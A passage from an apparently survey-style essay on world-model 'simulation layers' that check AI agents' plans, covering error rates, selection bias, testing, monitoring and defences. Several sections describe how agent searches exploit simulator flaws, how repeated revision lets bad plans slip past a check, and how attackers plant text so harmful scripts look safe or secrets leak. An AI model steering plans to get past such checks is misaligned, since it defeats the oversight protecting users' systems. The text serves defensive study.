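| SciWorld | 45.4% | 42.1% | 41.1% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 99.5% | 99.9% | 91.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 30.2% | 21.8% | 20.1% | 0.67 |

TextWorld is the best evidence that many mistakes don't matter. The model's one-step predictions exactly matched the real game only 70.6% of the time. If every mismatch had ruined a plan, and mismatches were independent, fewer than 20% of five-step plans would have worked.

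In WebShop, the main difficulty was predicting search results. When Li and colleagues started the rollout from real search results, GPT-4o's ratio rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. They report this for only one agent, but the method is easy to copy because a search changes nothing in the shop. An agent can run the real search and simulate only what follows.

The ratio also depends on the agent. GPT-4o-mini reached only 0.70 in SciWorld and 0.71 in TextWorld. Li and colleagues attribute these low ratios to weaker agents taking actions unlike those in the training records, which came from GPT-4o. They also say that stronger agents such as GPT-5 reliably exceed 0.90, but in their own results GPT-5 reached 0.89 in SciWorld and 0.61 in WebShop.

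In a smaller experiment in SciWorld, one world model learned from runs by GPT-4o alone and another from runs by four different agents. Using the four-agent data raised GPT-4o-mini's ratio from 0.49 to 0.81 but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 0.87 to 0.75. Revising plans could also make predictions less reliable, because an agent whose obvious plans have failed the check may try unusual ones that differ from the runs the world model learned from.

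A simulation layer needs a slightly different number, the share of plans successful in the simulator that also succeed in reality. The survey by Li and colleagues describes the consistency ratio this way, but the original paper defines it differently, and the two definitions can give different values. In TextWorld, GPT-4o-mini succeeded in every task inside the world model, but only 69% of its plans worked when replayed in the real environment. A layer that relied on those predictions would have approved all the plans, including the 31% that failed. In WebShop, the success rates inside the model and on replay were close. The consistency ratio there was low mainly because agents found fewer successful sequences inside the model than in the real shop.

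### Picking the best-looking plan

A layer that picks the plan with the highest predicted success tends to pick one it has overrated. Suppose eight plans would each succeed 60% of the time, and the layer's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The largest of eight such errors is on average 1.42 standard deviations above zero, so the highest estimate averages about 74%. With 100 such plans, it would average about 85%, enough to reach the threshold in the earlier example, although the chosen plan would still succeed only 60% of the time.

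*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect in decision analysis, though Harrison and March had described it in 1984. In the paper's simplest example, three options are all worth zero and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so whoever chooses it should expect to be disappointed by that amount, even though each estimate is correct on average. The disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart, a finding that Smith and Winkler (2007) upheld when they corrected some of the paper's figures.

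Picking the highest score is still sensible when the plans really differ. If true values and errors are both normally distributed, the expected true success of a plan is

m + h² × (score − m)

where m is the average score and h² is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences. Suppose the true success rates average 0.60 and vary with a standard deviation of 0.10, the same as the errors. Then h² is 0.5. The best of eight plans scores about 0.80 on average and really succeeds about 70% of the time. The choice has gained 0.10 over a random plan, but the layer should compare 0.70 with its threshold, not 0.80.

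Accepting only plans that pass a threshold makes the overstatement larger when most proposals are bad. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) calculates this for systems that keep a change if it appears to help. The same calculation applies to a plan that succeeds 75% of the time and is checked against a threshold of 0.85, with the same errors of 0.10. The plan passes about 16% of the time. When it passes, its score averages about 0.90, which is 0.15 too high, even though the layer's errors average zero across all its scores.

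### Trying again until something passes

Revision has a similar effect even if the layer never compares two plans. Suppose every plan an agent proposes for a task is bad, and the layer has an independent 10% chance of wrongly accepting each one. The chance that it accepts at least one in n attempts is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 27% for three attempts and 65% for ten. To keep that chance below 10% over ten attempts, the layer could accept only about 1% of bad plans.

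An approval also means less when it comes late. Suppose an agent produces good plans for 80% of tasks and bad plans for the other 20%, however often it tries. The layer accepts 90% of good plans and 10% of bad ones, with independent errors:

| Attempt on which a plan passes | Chance that the plan is good |
|---|---|
| First | 97% |
| Second | 80% |
| Third | 31% |
| Fourth | 5% |

Good plans nearly always pass on the first attempt, so if a plan is still being revised after several rejections, the agent probably can't solve the task. Real agents learn something from feedback, so their later plans may be better than this example assumes. But a score high enough to justify accepting the first plan may not justify accepting the fourth, and a fixed threshold doesn't account for this.

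The errors aren't fully independent either. A simulator with no rule about metal accepts the soup plan on every attempt. If a simulator detects a hazard only in some descriptions, its feedback can steer the agent towards a description in which it misses the hazard. Suppose a world model flags the spoon in the bowl, and the agent responds by putting a lid on the bowl. If the model then leaves the spoon out of the next predicted state, the revised plan passes even though the spoon is still in the bowl.

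More checks before a purchase didn't reliably help in WebShop. Li and colleagues suggest the changed context as a reason, and selection may be another. Qian and colleagues describe a different way repeated simulation can fail, in which an agent sends the simulator an unclear request and gets back an ambiguous scenario that doesn't resolve the uncertainty.

### When a search finds the model's mistakes

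A systematic error always favours the same kind of plan, which a thorough search will tend to find, whereas random errors favour a different plan each time. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) traces the use of "exploiting" for learned models back to at least 1996, and the term "model exploitation" to Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) and Janner and colleagues (2019). Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a learned model of a shooting game, where it found movements that stopped the model's monsters from firing, a trick that didn't work in the real game.

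A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The 2026 paper calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that does better in the real environment. The paper proves that every model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or rates them all the same, provided the agent can freely vary the probability of each action. The proof doesn't show that an agent will find the misranked policies, or that the error is large enough to matter.

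The paper therefore also calculates how far ahead an agent can plan without risking a large reversal. If each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, no reversal by more than ε is possible up to a horizon of

((1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)) / 2

where δ is the largest total variation distance for any single step. With δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the reward of one perfect step, the safe horizon is 11 steps. A model ten times as accurate extends it only to about 33, because the horizon grows roughly with the square root of accuracy. This is a worst-case guarantee, so many longer plans will still be safe.

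Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how often a search exploits a model. They used three published world models that, like Verify2Act's, predict image features. In their Wall task, an agent must go through a door between two rooms. A standard planner samples 300 sequences of movements, keeps the 30 whose predicted result is closest to the goal, samples again around those, and repeats this for 30 rounds. After every round, the researchers executed the current plan in a conventional simulator that served as the real environment.

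With each round of revision, the predicted result got closer to the goal, but actual success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. After the normal 30 rounds, the final plan failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. The model's own score was barely better than guessing at separating these failing plans from successful ones (AUROC 0.51, where 0.5 is guessing).

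The cause was an error in the training data. For each unit of action, the agent moved two units in the images but only one in the recorded positions, so the model underestimated how far each action would move the agent. The search found plans that moved the agent too far and looked right only because of this error. The model's validation error was normal, so an ordinary accuracy test didn't reveal the problem. After further training on corrected positions, success rose to 82%.

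More searching didn't help, and stopping early helped only partly:

| Planner | Wall | Moving a cube | Two rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard search | 39% | 64% | 77% |
| Three times as many candidates | 45% | 59% | 76% |
| Twice as many rounds | 28% | 64% | 75% |
| Stopped at a round chosen on other problems | 56% | 68% | 77% |
| Standard search with a round-trip check | 76% | 79% | 81% |

The round-trip check in the last row uses a small additional network to infer the total movement between two consecutive predicted states. If the planned movements don't add up to the same total, the check penalizes the plan. The check helped most where the search had done the most damage. In six other combinations of model, task and planner, the search lost at most 8% of the problems it had solved, and the check lowered success in five of them, in one case from 67% to 52%. Some of these drops may be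 due to chance, but they suggest measuring the damage before adding the check.

Each search in this experiment compared 9,000 candidates, but a language-model agent may revise its plan only ten times. The agent is therefore less likely to come across a flaw in the simulator, unless the feedback steers its revisions toward one.

### One model in several roles

Some systems use the same language model to write a plan, predict its results and judge them. WebDreamer did this with GPT-4o. *SPIRAL* (Zhang, Ganapavarapu and colleagues, 2026) also gives one model three roles. A planner proposes the next use of a software tool, a simulator writes a plausible response, and a critic scores the step. Removing the simulator lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 97% to 69% on one set of tasks and from 98% to 93% on another. But the tests didn't measure whether the three roles made the same mistakes.

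A model that simulates its own plans can catch some of its mistakes, since predicting the result of given steps is often easier than choosing them. It is less likely to catch a false assumption. If the model wrongly assumes that metal-rimmed bowls are microwave-safe, it may choose such a bowl, predict hot soup and approve the plan. The planner also tends to avoid faults it recognises, so the faults that reach the simulator are more often ones the same model overlooks.

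Shared errors reduce the value of an additional check. Suppose the simulator and the judge each miss a share p of bad plans, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If each check misses 10% of bad plans and the misses are independent, 1% of bad plans get past both. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% get past. If both checks always miss the same plans, 10% get past, and the judge catches no additional bad plans.

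Separate models reduce this risk only as far as their errors differ. In *False Prophets*, for example, world models from two companies predicted the same non-existent network connection. A rule-based checker or a sandbox is more likely to make different mistakes, because its predictions don't come from a language model's training data. Separate models can also interpret states differently. Li and colleagues note in their survey that an agent has to work with states in the exact form the world model produces, and that differences in vocabulary or level of detail can silently make rollouts worse.

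### Remedies and their limits

Shorter predictions accumulate fewer errors, but a layer that predicts only one step ahead would approve deleting the old records in step 4 and miss the loading failure in step 9. The rollout should extend from an action that the agent can't undo to the last step that depends on it. If that is too many steps to predict reliably, the agent can sometimes reorder the plan, for example by testing the replacement records before it deletes the old ones.

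Simulating again after each observation limits the error to the steps that remain. With e = 0.01, the possible error for a 20-step plan is 0.20 at the start but only 0.05 when five steps are left. In the Wall task, when Tian and colleagues stopped each search after ten rounds, the first plan solved 54% of problems. A second plan, starting from wherever the agent ended up, raised this to 88%. Replanning works only if the agent can recover from the first plan. More checks also mean more false alarms. If each check wrongly stops a good plan 2% of the time, and these errors are independent, 20 checks will interrupt about a third of good plans.

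A limit on attempts rules out few solvable tasks if good plans usually pass quickly. In the example with the table of attempts, stopping after two attempts would still let through 99% of the tasks that the agent can solve, and it would cut the share of unsolvable tasks that end in false acceptance from 65% to 19%. The limit has to count every new plan for the same task, or the agent could reset the count by starting a new plan.

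Disagreement among several world models can show that a plan has reached an unfamiliar situation. Tian and colleagues compared five versions of one model and penalised plans on which the versions disagreed. Success in the Wall task rose from 39% to 61%, still below the 76% achieved with the round-trip check. Running several models takes more computation, and the models can agree on a wrong prediction if they learned the same mistake from the same data.

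A fresh check re-estimates the selected plan's success using only new rollouts. If the errors came from chance variation between rollouts, the second estimate for the best-looking of the eight equal plans would average 0.60 instead of 0.74. If the simulator itself is wrong, the second estimate has the same error. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model is accurate and calibrated on average, and the check uses separate data. Optimising still leads to a region where data are sparse and the model is wrong, so the model predicts a large benefit for its recommended option when the real benefit is zero.

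The fresh check should therefore use a different kind of simulator where possible, or read the relevant facts from the real system. Its result should also be final. If the agent can try another plan after a failed check, the check becomes part of the selection, and a bad plan can eventually pass it by luck too.

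## How should a simulation layer be tested and protected?

A developer has to compare a simulation layer's verdicts with what happens, before and after starting to rely on it. The layer also needs protection because outsiders may be able to influence its predictions.

### Test plans with known outcomes

The developer can find out what a plan actually does by running it on a disposable copy of the real system, or in a physics simulator that the layer doesn't use. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey of world-model safety that a simulator used as the reference may omit the same things as the system under test, a weakness that GAVEL's near-perfect scores had.

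The most important results are the share of bad plans that the layer accepts and the share of good plans that it rejects. To show that the false acceptance rate is below 1%, the layer has to stop about 300 bad plans without a miss, by the same calculation as for rare violations. An agent that fails 5% of the time would have to write about 6,000 plans to produce that many bad ones. It is quicker to plant faults in working plans, for example by adding a metal spoon to the bowl. Planted faults may be easier to detect than natural ones, so the developer should report results for the two separately.

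Testers should also measure calibration separately for dangerous actions. Suppose a layer predicts a 95% chance of success for each of 1,000 plans. 950 are routine, and 95% of those succeed. The other 50 delete data, and only 60% succeed. Across all 1,000 plans, the prediction is less than two percentage points too high, but for deletions it is 35 points too high. Wang and colleagues recommend measuring calibration separately by type of hazard, by severity and by how far ahead the model predicts.

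The test should also include deliberately hard cases. Imgrund and colleagues generated theirs cheaply with a free language model. For each category, they gave it a few general descriptions, such as a script that calculates a Fibonacci number, combined with modifiers such as "a computation that should take a few minutes". They published all 700 scripts, but only 88 end in failure, so a developer who wants to measure false acceptances would have to add more failing scripts.

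If the layer chooses between plans, its ranking needs a test too. Wang and colleagues propose running the same candidate plans from the same starting state in the world model and in an independent simulator, then calculating the selection regret:

regret = U(τ*) − U(τ̂)

Regret is U(τ*) − U(τ̂), where U is a plan's value in the independent simulator, τ* is the best acceptable candidate and τ̂ is the candidate the world model prefers. Suppose three plans have U values of 10, 8 and −90. Choosing the second gives a regret of 2 and choosing the third gives 100, so the measure gives harmful mistakes more weight. Regret only compares the candidates with each other, so it can be low even when all of them are poor. Wang and colleagues present this test as a recommendation, not an established standard.

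These tests measure the layer's verdicts. A pilot with and without the layer is still necessary to find out whether its interventions improve results.

### Why similar text is a poor test

Developers often score a text-based world model by how closely its predictions resemble the real text. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond State Consistency* that this can be misleading. They made two altered versions of real observations, one missing content that didn't matter for the agent's next action and the other missing the object that the action needed. A useful measure should score the first version higher.

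| Measure | Irrelevant content removed | Needed object removed |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of words (F1) | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Similarity of meaning (BERTScore) | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4o's comparison of the two texts | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| Whether an agent chooses the same action | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Behaviour consistency | 0.76 | 0.10 |

The three measures that compare texts ranked the version that made the next action impossible as better, because removing one object leaves most of the text unchanged. Behaviour consistency, the measure behind the BehR training method, ranked the versions correctly. That result is less informative than the failure of the text measures, because behaviour consistency directly measures a reference agent's support for the next action, so a correct ranking was almost guaranteed.

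Huang and colleagues then used behaviour consistency to further train the world models in *From Word to World*. For each action, the model generated five predictions, and training favoured those that changed the reference agent's behaviour least.

The researchers evaluated the result with a stricter version of the consistency ratio, called the *pairwise consistency ratio*. It considers only the tasks an agent solves when acting directly in the real environment. The ratio is the share of those tasks that are also solved when the researchers take the agent's actions from the world model and replay them in the real environment. Suppose an agent solves tasks 1 to 40 directly, and its replayed plans solve tasks 21 to 60. The ordinary ratio is 40/40, or 1, even though the replayed plans fail on half of the tasks the agent solved directly. The pairwise ratio is 20/40, or 0.5.

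These are the results for one world model on 200 WebShop tasks:

| Agent | Tasks solved directly | Pairwise ratio before | Pairwise ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29 | 0.345 | 0.483 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33 | 0.455 | 0.485 |
| GPT-4o | 38 | 0.760 | 0.840 |
| GPT-5 | 78 | 0.730 | 0.740 |

The ratios make the gains look larger than they are. Qwen3-8B kept four more of its successes, GPT-4o about three, and the other two agents about one each. The ratio rose in 13 of the 16 combinations of agent, world model and environment and stayed the same in the other three, so the method probably helps. But Qwen3-8B was also the reference agent during training. When another model was used instead, Qwen3-8B kept at most one more success than before.

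The method reduced false successes for the weakest agents. Qwen3-0.6B solved none of 200 TextWorld games, but it appeared to solve 85 inside the original world model. After the additional training, it appeared to solve 19. For Qwen3-1.7B, false successes fell from 69 to 34.

Additional training of the world model helped a stronger agent, Qwen3-32B, much less. The agent solved every game inside the original world model, but only 49% of its action sequences worked in the real game. After the training, these figures were 99.5% and 52%, so a simulation layer that relied on the improved model would still approve a failing plan in almost half of the games.

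Behaviour consistency can also miss a hazard that the agent would ignore. If the reference agent would start the microwave whether or not the description mentions the spoon, a prediction that omits the spoon still gets a perfect score. A simulation layer therefore also needs a test that checks the prediction against the real state for every fact its constraints mention.

Another test is to change the action and see whether the prediction changes correctly. Given the same kitchen, the world model should predict a spoon in the microwave for the original soup plan and no spoon for the repaired one. Recordings of past runs rarely provide this comparison, because each shows only what followed the action the agent took.

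### Monitoring after deployment

Once the layer is in use, every plan that the agent carries out provides another test. The system can store each prediction and compare it with the real result. For states made of numbers, Wang and colleagues write the error as

e = ‖ŝ − s‖

where ŝ is the predicted next state and s is the observed one. For text, the comparison should cover relevant facts, not wording. A large error can mean that the world model is wrong, the real system has changed, a sensor has failed or someone is interfering, and the number alone doesn't show which. A small error doesn't prove that the next action is safe.

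Suppose 95% of approved plans have succeeded in the past, and then 12 of the next 100 fail. If the failure rate were still 5%, 12 or more failures would occur only about 0.4% of the time. That is a good reason to stop automatic approval and investigate. For actions that can't be undone, 12 failures may already be too many, so the system should also compare its predictions about harmless steps, which are far more common, with the actual results. Experts also need to review a sample of refused plans to estimate how often good ones are rejected.

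The records should include the world model's version, the action, any intervention and the reason for it. Otherwise, if a person rescues a failing plan, the record may look like an ordinary success. A world model later trained on such records would become more likely to predict success for plans that would fail without help.

Some changes are known in advance, such as a software update, a new company workflow or a new gripper on the robot. The layer should stop automatically approving the affected actions as soon as the change takes effect, without waiting for errors. If a company changes how it assigns equipment, predictions about equipment need new tests, but predictions about calendar entries may still be usable.

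Wang and colleagues recommend comparing a new version of the world model with the old one on a fixed set of cases, then letting the new one make predictions alongside the old one without the power to approve actions. If the results get worse, the developer should be able to restore the previous combination of model, thresholds and software. Wang and colleagues found little research that follows a system through repeated updates, so there is not much evidence on how well these procedures work.

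### When outsiders can influence the simulator

Agents read web pages, emails and program files that other people wrote, and some of this text also reaches the simulator. An attacker can use such text to trigger an error that would otherwise be rare. Imgrund and colleagues describe three kinds of harm.

A wrong forecast can lead to the approval of a harmful action. An attacker who knows what the simulator gets wrong can supply a program that looks harmless in simulation but damages the real system.

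The simulator's history can also leak. A world model needs earlier commands and results to predict the next state, so it may keep a password or key after the user has deleted it from the real system. An attacker might get the agent to reveal the world model's output. Even without seeing that output, they might learn something about the history by watching which commands the layer allows.

Long simulations can be expensive because the operator pays for all the text the world model generates, then pays again when the agent reads the prediction. They may also keep the simulator too busy to check other plans.

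Imgrund and colleagues demonstrated wrong predictions and excessively long outputs, but they published no complete attack on an agent. The risk of leaks is therefore inferred from how such systems work rather than from a measured attack.

### Countermeasures and their limits

The same paper recommends several defences:

| Measure | Benefit | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Give the simulator facts about the real system, such as the operating system, processor and current load | It no longer has to assume a typical computer | Facts can change before execution, and the model must have learned from varied systems to use them |
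| Fix random values and dates before simulating | The simulation and the real run use the same values | It can't fix the order in which simultaneous processes finish |
| Run several rollouts | Different results reveal that chance matters | Language models choose random outcomes in a biased way |
| Limit text, running time and memory | One request can't use unlimited resources | Stopping a program early can leave its work half done |
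| Remove comments and unused code, and train on misleading examples | The model has fewer chances to follow planted instructions | Some planted text may still look like part of the model's own instructions |

Fixing a value in simulation works only if the real run uses the same value. Suppose a script deletes every backup that wasn't made today. If the layer simulates it at 23:59, the script keeps the latest backup, but a real run two minutes later deletes it. The layer should look up the date, write it into the script, and then simulate and execute that same version.

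A time limit stops a program that would otherwise run forever, but it can also stop a database update halfway through. Time limits are safest for programs that can resume or undo unfinished work.

Their general advice is to treat both the agent and the world model as untrusted components. The world model therefore shouldn't have passwords or be able to run commands, and its approval shouldn't override other controls. The system can also replace secrets with placeholders before they enter the history, although some predictions may depend on the real values. These precautions limit the damage from a wrong forecast but don't make forecasts more accurate.

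Imgrund and colleagues did not test any of these measures, and they don't consider the list complete.

### Keeping predictions apart from observations

A layer can also require observed facts, rather than predicted ones, before it approves a plan. *Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning* (Qu, 2026) describes a system that stores the two separately. It uses predictions to narrow down the candidate plans, but only observations can justify carrying one out.

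The system starts with several plans, each with a list of preconditions. For a precondition that it hasn't observed, a world model estimates the probability μ that it is true and gives a separate uncertainty score, σ. The system then works as follows:

1. If μ is close to 0.5 or σ is too high, it checks the fact in the environment and stores the answer as observed.
2. Otherwise, it stores the more likely answer as a prediction.
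3. In both cases, it drops the plans that need a different answer.
4. When no open preconditions remain, it picks the best remaining plan and verifies it using observed facts alone, along with anything that follows from them.

Suppose one soup plan takes the bowl from the counter and another takes it from the fridge. If the world model predicts with high confidence that the bowl is on the counter, the system drops the fridge plan, but it can't approve the counter plan until it has observed the bowl there. The system also bases new predictions only on observed facts, so a wrong prediction can't lead to more wrong predictions.

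If the initial facts are correct and the verifier makes no mistakes, the probability that an approved plan is feasible is at least

1 − Σ ε(p)

where ε(p) is the probability that the system observed fact p wrongly, added up over all the facts it checked. With five such facts and a 1% chance of error for each, the plan is feasible with a probability of at least 95%. The world model's errors don't appear in the formula.

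Wrong predictions can still prevent success by eliminating the only good plan. In the published procedure, the system also doesn't go back to check a fact it has only predicted. If verification depends on that fact, the verifier rejects the plan and the agent has to plan again.

The system averaged a 98.7% success rate on 134 ALFWorld tasks, compared with 98.3% for an earlier agent, WALL-E 2.0, a difference of less than one task. It succeeded on 88% in the initial round and needed several rounds of learning from failures to reach 98.7%. In SciWorld, it scored 58.6 on unfamiliar tasks, compared with 54.8 for WKM, which predicts missing facts without checking them.

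The best evidence for the verifier is that removing it raised the failure rate in ALFWorld from 2% to 9% and doubled the average number of planning rounds from three to six. When Qu kept the verifier but removed the rule for choosing between checking and predicting, the failure rate was 4%. The paper also claims that the system needs fewer planning rounds than other agents, but it compares them only on success.

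This approach could have caught the clean-up script that deletes system programs. If the plan had listed "the project variable is set" as a precondition, the layer would have had to read the variable before approving the script. But someone or something has to list that precondition. A feasible plan can still do harm, and the verifier would approve the soup plan if nothing in its preconditions or goal ruled out metal. Checking a fact can also change the environment, as when a robot opens a container to look inside. The safest checks before an action that can't be undone are those that only read information.

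### Controls that don't depend on a forecast

Permissions limit what an agent can do even if every prediction is wrong. An agent running as an ordinary user normally can't delete the system programs in /bin, whatever the world model predicts about the script. It can still delete the user's own documents, which it may need access to for its work. Isolation similarly limits which files, networks and machines a mistake can affect.

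Making actions reversible reduces the harm from a wrong approval. An agent can archive old records instead of deleting them, or save an email as a draft instead of sending it. In the earlier threshold example, with a benefit of 10 and a loss of 5 from refusing, suppose archiving reduces the loss from a failed plan from 990 to 90. The plan then needs a predicted chance of success of 85% instead of 98.5%. Reversibility helps most when predictions are imprecise. It doesn't help with information that has already left the system, because disclosure can't be undone.

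A person can supply knowledge that no simulator has, such as whether a customer asked for a refund. But if the approval screen shows only the forecast, the person may repeat the simulator's mistake. For the clean-up script, a reviewer could approve "removes old build files" without seeing that the actual path is /bin. The screen should show the exact action and mark which statements are observations and which are predictions. People may stop reading carefully if they have to approve every harmless step, so it makes sense to request approval only for actions with serious consequences.

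Wang and colleagues recommend that safeguards rely on evidence that is at least partly independent. For example, a force limit in a robot's arm still works when the planner and the simulator both rely on a faulty camera image. Such controls can't replace simulation, because a system with permission to make payments can still make one that isn't sensible.

### Use outside research

In a paper for a November 2026 workshop, Imgrund and colleagues wrote that they knew of no publicly available agent system relying on world models. They were probably thinking of products, since research systems such as WebDreamer had already used predictions to choose actions on live websites. Their statement also doesn't cover rule-based simulators like the one in AIvilization, which checks agents' plans in a public online world.

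Recent announcements mostly describe uses other than checking plans. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Ding, 2026) presents the terminal model tested in *False Prophets* as a place to train agents and as preparation for further training. Google announced Genie 4 on 27 October 2026 and released it at first only to a small number of testers. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model that can simulate humans* reports that it generates interactive scenes that stay consistent for up to two minutes, and that Google suggests using them to train robots and agents.

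The closest counterexample to the statement comes from robotics. On 30 September 2026, the video company Runway presented Praxis-1, a robot controller built on a world model. In *Runway*, an essay in a newsletter that his company sponsors, Germanidis reports that the robot maker Standard Bots is working with Runway to deploy Praxis-1 on Standard Bots' arms. Praxis-1 produces the robot's actions itself, so it isn't a check on another agent's plans.

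None of these announcements describes a public product in which a trained world model approves or refuses a language-model agent's actions. The narrower version of the statement therefore appears to be true, although a company could be using such a check internally without announcing it.
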